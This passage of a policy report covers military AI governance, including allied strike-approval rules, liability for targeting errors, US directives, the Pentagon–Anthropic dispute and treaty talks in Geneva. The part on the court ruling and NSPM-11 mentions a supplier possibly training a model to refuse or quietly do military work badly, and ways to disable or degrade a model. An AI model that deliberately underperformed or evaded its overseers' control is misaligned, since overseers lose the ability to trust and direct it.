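The network's designers must also decide what happens if an officer does not respond. Suppose each of the three countries has an officer on duty with a 90% chance of responding within five seconds, independently of the others. If all three must approve, the chance that they all respond in time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of strikes will lapse even if nobody objects. If silence counts as consent, nearly every strike will go ahead, but an officer who wants to object will be too late one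 time in ten. A country could hold a red card under either arrangement, but it would be much less reliable under the second.

National rules are easier to apply when commanders have more time to decide. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner's model, including 30 seconds for legal advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" In the article's proposed script, the legal officer checks whether people can verify the target without relying on the AI, and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the standard the tool reflects. Nobody could complete those checks in five seconds, so for a decision that fast, Australia would have to answer such questions before the mission and build the answers into the system.

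### Who answers for the drilling truck?

Suppose the "launcher" is a truck carrying a drilling rig, and the munition kills its crew. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026), Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, identifies three candidates for responsibility: the state whose platform struck, the state whose sensors cued the strike, and the commander who set the network's threshold for attacking. Oktenli objects that nobody has designated one of them in advance.

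Existing law is clearer about the states' responsibility than this suggests. C's forces launched the munition, so C is responsible if the attack broke IHL. It may not have, since a reasonable mistake based on good information is not always a violation. C's position is much weaker if it never tested B's model on civilian trucks or knew that the model confused drilling rigs with launchers.

B is unlikely to be liable under Article 16 for the first such mistake. But the case that B had the required knowledge becomes stronger if its engineers know that the model often makes this error and B keeps supplying it for unlawful attacks in an area full of drilling rigs. A may have done nothing wrong if its sensor reported the truck's position accurately.

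The commander who configured the network could come from a fourth country and be working for NATO. Lawyers could then argue about whether that country, NATO or both should answer for the settings. The allies could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing before an operation who will investigate mistakes and pay compensation. The agreement would not remove any state's obligations to the victims.

Extra time did not prevent civilian deaths in a slower strike in Afghanistan. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz asked American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. An informant had said that only insurgents were there. The American crews suggested flying low over the crowd first, but the colonel refused. The bombs killed dozens of civilians, although at every stage there was a person who could have stopped the strike. German prosecutors closed their investigation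 because the colonel had not believed that civilians were present, and German courts later denied the victims' relatives compensation.

### Can a machine read a country's rules?

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its authority threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold and log which one it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises.

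For the three states in the example, the result might look like this:

| Rule | State A | State B | State C | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each strike? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum confidence that the target is military | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Minimum distance from an inhabited building | 500 metres | 300 metres | 200 metres | 500 metres |

Before the mission, A would know that B and C do not require approval for each strike, and B would know that C accepts much less certainty in identification. After an error, investigators could check whether the system had obeyed the combined rules. They could also learn from the log that a supplier knew about earlier mistakes, which would help to establish liability for assistance.

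But several important rules are difficult to write this way. No alliance has common numbers for civilian harm or military advantage in a proportionality judgment. The American standard is flexible by design, so a fixed threshold would capture only how Washington chose to apply it on one mission. Confidence scores are also an unreliable common measure. In fog, a model may be right only 80% of the time when its confidence score is 95%. Allies would need to declare error rates on the same test images. Otherwise, the strictest number in the table might not produce the most careful strike.

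Publishing the rules carries a risk too. In *Allied Autonomy*, Oktenli suggests that allies publish profiles showing when their systems may attack, when they must ask a human and how to stop them. Oktenli also warns that adversaries can learn where an alliance hesitates and probe it there, which a detailed public profile would make easier. Allies could share the exact thresholds in secret and publish only the general categories. Oktenli's common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system seems easier to defend, because it does not require the allies to agree on when to fire.

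*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version. The weapon itself would check its permitted area, period and target classes, so these limits would still apply if jamming cut it off from command. Contracts between national systems would govern how they interact in a coalition. This would help with limits that a computer can measure, such as a boundary on a map, but it would not determine whether a strike on a rocket launcher beside a clinic was proportionate.

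Applying the strictest rule also gives countries a reason to leave the shared system. If waiting for A's approval would give the launcher time to fire at C's soldiers, C might disconnect its munition and attack with its own sensors. The shared log would then contain no record of the strike. The Americans did something similar in 1999 when they ran their own missions outside NATO's common process. A better rule might apply A's limits only while A's data or equipment contributes to the attack. That would keep A out of a strike it opposed, as a red card does, without letting A control everything C does.

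### The strictest rule or the loosest?

Some evidence suggests that stricter allies can restrain a coalition. French objections spared targets in Belgrade. More recently, Gent told C4ISRNET that differences between allies over letting autonomous sensors fire weapons remained a hurdle, so the permissive members had not imposed their rules on the rest. A NATO official told Defense One (2025) that some members have legal limits on engaging drones and others need political approval first, but added that "it's all being smoothed out".

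NATO has also been looking for ways to require fewer approvals. DroneXL (2026) reported in June on a plan to let NATO's top commander move air defences and set their readiness without first getting each member government's formal approval. That could weaken national vetoes without changing any country's legal standard. But the plan concerned air defence, where the targets are often uncrewed drones, so we can infer little from it about whether governments would give up control over strikes on people.

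The evidence for a pull towards looser rules mainly concerns the software allies use. The Cove says Australian commanders work in practice to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting system. If so, an ally's software can determine which standard applies where Australian doctrine leaves that open. The article gives no example of a strike that Australia would have refused under its own standard, so we can't tell how often this changes the outcome. The Lieber Institute analysis raises a similar doubt about European programmes that contain American cloud services and sensor software. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that common standards built on American software would make Europe dependent on it. Dependence makes a strict standard harder to enforce, though it does not prove that standards have fallen.

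Joint aircraft projects may provide better evidence. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter that will fly with autonomous drones. Italy joined the September 2025 statement on autonomous weapons, while Britain and Japan did not. The partners could give the drones a single setting for human approval of attacks or let each air force choose its own. If Italy can require a person to approve each attack without asking the other two, it need not move closer to their rules because it shares their design.

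An ally that buys a finished product needs a contract that gives it the same freedom. Under the SAFE rule on drone software, a European ministry could have its contractor raise the confidence threshold or make silence count as refusal. Without such a rule, the ministry might need a foreign supplier's permission to follow its own standard.

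## How has United States policy moved since the principles were agreed?

American policy on human judgment rests on documents that a new president can replace. Officials in Joe Biden's administration wrote the Political Declaration and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and NATO uses similar wording on judgment. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has not withdrawn from either set of principles, though it declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text. But Trump and his officials have changed many of the rules that put the principles into practice. The United States is therefore a hard test of how well a non-binding promise holds after the officials who made it have left.

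### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strategy's goal was to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. It also let a board waive requirements not set by statute, which might include parts of Directive 3000.09. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly had become more dangerous than using AI that does not do exactly what its users intend.

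Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. A company that accepts this wording cannot forbid a use the law allows. No American statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, so the wording would let the Pentagon build a supplier's model into such a weapon. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

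Anthropic already supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Amodei said publicly that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government normally worries about supply-chain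 risk when a hostile party might tamper with a product. Liang calls the action against an American technology company unprecedented.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the summer, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. The judges had to decide whether the department could exclude a supplier on those grounds, but not whether anyone may lawfully use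 an AI model in an autonomous weapon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a small number to forecast from.

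### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders faster adoption of AI by the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work.

Section 3(a) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", the directive's central requirement, so Hegseth could keep, define or remove that requirement without disobeying the memorandum. Its only mention of human oversight is a criticism of competitors for fielding autonomous technology with little regard for it.

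Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could interfere with a targeting model in several ways:

- It could close the Pentagon's account, if the model runs on the company's own computers. The remedy would be to run a copy on government computers.
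- It could let a licence key expire. A contract could require a key that keeps working.
- It could send an update that makes the model refuse some tasks. Government staff could test and approve each update before installing it.
- It could train the model to refuse those tasks before delivery. In that case the company changes nothing later, and it is unclear whether the memorandum's wording covers the refusal. The government could simply decline to buy that version.

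This rule has a good military reason, since a commander should not lose a system during a battle because a supplier objects to the war. But it also constrains a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault. An engineer who learns that an update makes a model confuse ambulances with armoured vehicles could tell the Pentagon but could not switch the model off without permission, so safety would depend on how quickly an official answers.

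Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontracts. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if it needs the supplier, but must report it within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, singled out this clause in a warning to clients. The clause covers more than the conduct at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Because the policies also require reliable AI and forbid unlawful surveillance, an agency could in theory drop a supplier for being careless as well as for being too cautious.

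Section 3(f) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance contained a framework that listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The same nuclear rule appeared in the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear strategy, so rescinding the framework did not by itself permit an automated launch, but it did remove a public list of things agencies must not do. NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex.

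NSM-25 had also required the Pentagon to study whether it could develop and share military AI with selected allies, which is very close to the coordinated development that NSCAI wanted. NSPM-11 mentions allies only once, in section 4(e). That section requires the director of national intelligence to collect information on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, and the secretary of state to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing the findings with them where appropriate. It treats allies as partners against a foreign threat but gives them no role in writing rules or building anything. Read literally, the section could also cover an ally's own regulations if Washington thought they harmed American competitiveness.

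NSPM-11 keeps some of NATO's six principles in different words. It requires AI to be lawful and reliable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is close to governability, though NATO's version specifically includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. NATO also asks its members to minimise unintended bias, such as a recogniser that works badly on some groups of people, while Trump's order forbids "ideological bias", which is a different problem. The two texts overlap a good deal, but the memorandum omits explainability and traceability, so a European officer could not assume that an American supplier was still required to make its software understandable.

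### Has the Pentagon issued the new directive?

No updated version of Directive 3000.09 appears to be public, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished an update without releasing it. Members of Congress may know more, since the department must notify them of any change. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are pressing ahead with the command, for which the department set new deadlines in December.

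Nobody outside the government can compare the old and new directives yet, but the 2023 text and the president's order show which passages to check when the new version appears.

| 2023 directive | What NSPM-11 asks for | What to check in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over force | Respect for the chain of command; no mention of human judgment | Whether the phrase survives, and whether anyone defines it |
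| Three senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding | Removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" | Fewer officials, only one review, or wider exemptions |
| Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions | Rigorous testing with standard methods | Whether troops can receive a weapon before the tests are complete |
| The rules cover weapons but not software that draws up target lists | Rules for all national security AI | Whether human judgment becomes a requirement for that software too |

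Opinions on the rewrite differ. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul, while Crowell & Moring thought the new version might radically change the American approach. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the survey experiments on killer robots, had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Wanting reliable weapons is a good reason for them to keep testing whether a weapon works, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep a person in control, since a weapon can reliably attack whatever its software selects.

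Even a published text would answer only part of the question. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the old review delayed a weapon. If it rarely did, removing it would change less than critics fear.

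### Who should set the limits?

The administration argues that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, lists preserving clear lines of accountability as one of the aims. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The public has no vote on who runs Anthropic, whereas voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and a court-martial can punish an officer.

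If every supplier set its own limits, an officer planning a strike might have to check several contracts. In a coalition, these limits would work like extra national caveats that no parliament had approved. A company could also change its terms after getting a new investor or chief executive, and the armed forces would struggle to train under rules that kept changing.

The argument is strongest against a company that can shut down a weapon during a mission. It is weaker against one that says before signing what it will not sell, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else, as it did after the quarrel with Anthropic. Katsas connects the two cases by reasoning that a company that disapproves of a use might quietly train its model to do it badly. Among other things, the California and Washington courts disagreed about whether that fear justified the label, although they were applying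 different laws.

Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the dispute left open the central question of who should draw the line. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen considers a lab, the executive's own reading of "lawful", the courts and Congress, and chooses Congress. The administration's argument arguably supports the same choice, since legislators are elected too and, unlike the president, do not command the forces that the limits would bind.

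Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" between the Biden and Trump memorandums, a judgment that carries some weight coming from a former Biden official. Horowitz welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy, because it has acted as though executive power had no limits. Accountability through the chain of command only works if somebody at the top accepts being held to account. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

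The Pentagon's reassurances can also mislead. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has "always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 directive does not require that, since it allows weapons that choose their own targets. If the Pentagon wants an operator to approve every attack, it could add that requirement when it rewrites the directive.

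### The Senate panel's bill

In June 2026 some senators tried to turn part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. Most of its text on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Another Democrat, Mark Kelly, pressed for the principle of "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

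The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added requirements that would make it more specific. Liang reports that a weapon would have to let operators supervise it and intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for returning to manual control, send its controllers adequate data, and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

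NOTUS complained that the Senate panel's bill did not detail what human judgment would look like. The bill indeed does not specify how long an operator must look at a target or whether a person must approve each one, but it is more specific about what the machine must be able to do. The 2023 directive probably allows the drone that searches farmland for tanks to continue after jamming has cut its radio link. Under the bill, a lawyer could argue that the drone must break off because nobody can supervise it any longer. Another lawyer could reply that the bill only requires the drone to allow supervision when the link works. Courts and officials would have to settle this, but the Pentagon couldn't rewrite the statute by itself.

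The bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With more work and much less money, the office could end up testing the weapons no better than before.

The House of Representatives took a looser approach, telling the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive but leaving most of the decisions to the department. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October the Senate text was still the committee's version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with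 the House bill. That month the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed in December. This new text provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its procurement and research sections would set standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. None of those sections' headings mentions human judgment, but Congress could put a general rule on it elsewhere in the act. As of 8 December the act was still a bill, and it was unclear whether the Senate panel's rule would become law.

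### Which changes create or remove a legal duty?

Political arguments about the American turn often run together speeches, orders, contracts and laws, though these have very different effects.

| Item | What changed by early December 2026 | Who has a legal duty as a result |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principles and the Political Declaration | Same words, with less American support | Nobody, before or after |
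| NSM-25 | NSPM-11 replaced it | Federal agencies must follow the new orders; outsiders cannot enforce them |
| Directive 3000.09 | The president ordered an update | The Pentagon must follow the 2023 version until it issues another |
| "Any lawful use" terms | New wording for contracts | Companies that sign them |
| Exclusion of Claude | One court upheld it and another ruled against a parallel measure | Pentagon offices and their contractors |
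| Senate panel's rule on human judgment | Still a proposal | Nobody yet |
| IHL | Unchanged | The United States, as before |

NSPM-11, like NSM-25, directs officials, and companies take on duties mainly through their contracts. The law still requires American forces to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions when they attack. The change affects policies that go beyond the legal minimum, which contain most of the rules on human judgment, testing and forbidden uses of AI.

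The principles did little to prevent these changes. No ally could sue over the rescission of NSM-25, and the meetings where endorsers of the Political Declaration might have asked about it had already stopped. But it is hard to find a promise that Washington has clearly broken. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence AI but does not specify how many or at what stage. If the new directive replaced three reviewers with one, the United States could still claim to comply. The same flexibility made the declaration acceptable to 58 states, including some that would never have agreed to the Pentagon's full procedure.

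The principles may still have some influence that is hard to see. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and responsible commanders, and an administration hostile to its predecessor's policy could have left those words out. Either the ideas had become normal practice among military lawyers and engineers, or Trump's officials would have wanted them anyway because reliable weapons work better in battle. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because the phrases that the memorandum dropped, such as "human judgment" and "traceability", have less obvious military value.

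### The risk to allies

On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the people a hasty rewrite of the directive might harm. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American troops. About a week later, before his 26 June deadline, he told NOTUS that he had not received an answer.

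Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger of an enemy sabotaging autonomous weapons at overseas bases. American forces can fight far from home because other governments let them use bases and fly through their airspace. An enemy could try to trick an autonomous weapon at one of those bases into shooting at a local ambulance. Even if the attack killed only a few people, the host's parliament might restrict American flights or close the base. On this reasoning, weakly tested weapons would give adversaries an easy way to split an alliance. Gallego didn't claim to have evidence that an adversary was planning this, but the danger gives Washington a selfish reason to test carefully and to tell its allies what it has deployed.

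European governments have said less in public than their analysts. The ICDS brief of November 2026 argues that the United States "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy because it was competing with China. According to the brief, the allies had stayed united on responsible AI largely because Washington led them, so the American shift weakened the common position as well as American policy. The brief sees NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's January strategy as signs of a cultural gap over regulation, and in response it calls for Europe to build its own military AI.

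That is one think tank's recommendation, and the allies do not all seem to share its priorities. The think tank is Estonian, but Estonia did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text. The brief also recommends that Europeans adopt military AI faster, and its criticism is partly about dependence on the United States, not only about safety.

NSPM-11 gives that complaint a concrete basis. It protects the American government from suppliers that might disable its systems, but it does not stop that government from disabling an ally's. Britain's worry about a "kill switch" would therefore remain even if every company complied fully. The EU's SAFE rule on drone software addresses the same worry.

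The memorandum restricts the limits that companies can impose on Washington, but other governments, including European buyers, can still impose limits on themselves. A German ministry could buy an American drone and require, in both the software and the contract, that a person approve each attack.

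## Have democracies backed or blocked a treaty?

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are among the democracies that have led the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Israel have opposed one. A treaty would bind every state that joined it, whereas a German rule that a person must approve each attack would bind only Germany.

### What the treaty would say

Most supporters want a two-part treaty that would ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable in any circumstances and regulate the use of the rest.

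The ICRC has recommended such rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, such as one that keeps learning after launch. For all other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of strikes. Commanders could use these weapons only where no civilians were present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

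The ICRC's version would treat some weapons quite differently from existing law:

| Weapon | ICRC's proposed treaty | Existing IHL |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition over an empty desert | Allowed, if a person can supervise it and its area and time are limited | Allowed |
| The same munition over a town | Forbidden, because civilians are present | Depends on the harm the commander should expect |
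| Drone that rewrites its own target list in flight | Banned if users cannot predict what it will attack | Depends on whether users can still direct it at lawful targets |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers | Banned | Allowed if it reliably spares civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering |

Supporters of a two-part treaty disagree about how much it should ban. France's narrower ban might permit a drone that hunts soldiers within limits set by an officer. A government can therefore favour a two-part treaty and still reject the ICRC's version.

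Opponents reply that existing IHL is enough. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Under IHL, the legality of an attack depends on its target and its effects, so bombing a bus full of civilians is unlawful whether a pilot or a program selected it. A treaty would also need a definition of autonomy, which new software could make obsolete. And if machines eventually became better than frightened soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, a ban on using them to target people would rule out the more accurate option.

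Most governments at the conference answered that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The dispute between Sari and the ICRC supports their view. If lawyers cannot agree whether a person must finish checking the target before launch, existing law leaves an important question open. A treaty could settle it, but governments could also agree on how to interpret existing law without one.

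In 2023 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States circulated draft articles, which they presented as describing what international humanitarian law already requires. The draft ruled out autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, which is probably its largest substantive difference from the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

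### How the allies voted at the United Nations

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on these resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December.

The UN resolutions have moved closer to a treaty each year. The first, in 2023, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum for discussing these weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2024) called its 166 votes in favour a record. In 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

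| Vote in the full Assembly | For–against–abstained | United States | Australia, Japan and South Korea | Other allies and partners that abstained or voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | For | Israel and Türkiye abstained |
| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | For | Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained |
| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | For | Israel voted against; Poland and Türkiye abstained |

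Most other NATO members voted for all three resolutions. India, the world's largest democracy, voted against the first.

The United States changed its vote after Trump returned to office, but the resolution's text had changed too. Biden's diplomats also opposed a binding treaty, and they could support a report or a new forum without giving up that position. They might have hesitated over the 2025 resolution as well, because it referred to future negotiations. The Trump administration was also voting against other disarmament texts. In the same session, according to the United Nations, it opposed a resolution on transparency in outer space that passed by 173 votes to 3, joined only by Israel and Ukraine. The American vote on autonomous weapons therefore partly reflected a wider change in the country's behaviour at the UN.

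In 2024, Poland and the Baltic states abstained on a resolution that the United States supported, so they were not simply following Washington. This complicates the idea that they stayed away from the 2026 REAIM text because they depend on the United States. Romania and Ukraine, which face the same threat from Russia, also abstained in 2024. A reluctance to limit weapons they might need against Russia probably explains more of the pattern in 2024 than it seemed to in 2026.

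The latest resolution won 163 votes in autumn 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty. The coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported 156 votes in the First Committee a year earlier. The total does not show whether any ally changed its position. States also find it easier to vote for these resolutions than to support a treaty, as the CCW's meeting in Geneva showed a few weeks later.

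### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference stalled as soon as it opened on 16 November 2026, because Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules and did the whole week's work informally. In his personal view, many delegations had come to see the EU as hypocritical, because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine but said comparatively little about Gaza. If so, European governments may find it harder to win support for new humanitarian rules, even from countries that want them.

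Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiations on a *protocol*, one of the separate agreements through which the CCW regulates particular weapons. Five already exist. The main proposal set a deadline of 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which would be about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 members. A government open to negotiating could still resist every ban, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

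Because the CCW decides by consensus, the majority had to offer the opponents something they would accept. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants legal rules, describes how the text changed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
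| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first major cut to the mandate removed the word "protocol", and with it the promise of a binding result. The last changes removed any commitment to negotiate and any indication of what the instrument should contain. Russia reportedly insisted on both removals, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

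Thursday's alternative would have changed very little, because the CCW's expert group already had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The final wording requires the experts to produce the instrument itself, not just a list of what it might contain. They have 2027 and 2028 to do it. According to Jurist's account of the draft final document, states will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is complete. Any state can still block a protocol at that point.

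It is harder to say how much of this was the United States' doing. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and Løvold blames Washington and Moscow together for weakening the text. But the objections he reports from the final hours came from Russia. Under a consensus rule, a government can benefit from another's veto without having to defend its own. While Russia was refusing, the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked the two o'clock version alone.

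### A step forward or two lost years?

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference and worked on the compromise with a Peruvian colleague, Elmer Schialer Salcedo. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward that showed progress was possible despite geopolitical tension. The ministry stressed that the agreement included all the main military powers, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). It said the consensus rule had prevented the binding mandate that most states wanted, and conceded that the main work still lay ahead.

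The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The Swiss and the ICRC largely agree on the facts but differ over what to compare the result with. It improves on the old mandate and leaves the experts with more than they would have had if the talks had collapsed, but it falls far short of what the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for. In 2023 he urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots recorded that year. An Associated Press report in Newsday from November 2026 described the deadline as one only for launching negotiations, and states missed that too.

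A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Its prospects depend on whether Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028, and neither gave any sign in Geneva of doing so. According to the Associated Press, activists say that combatants have already deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently in a few instances, but not widely. Delay could make a ban harder to agree on, because more armies could come to rely on these weapons during two more years of war.

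The conference revealed a disagreement among the allies that their shared principles had obscured. Belgium, a NATO member, proposed negotiations, and the United States opposed them. Both countries had endorsed the Political Declaration and NATO's six principles, neither of which required them to agree on whether the rules should be binding. NATO members had already split in half over a milder form of the question, the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. Democracies as well as autocracies opposed binding rules, with the United States and Israel taking the same side as Russia.

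### What Trump and Xi agreed

In the same month, Trump discussed military AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

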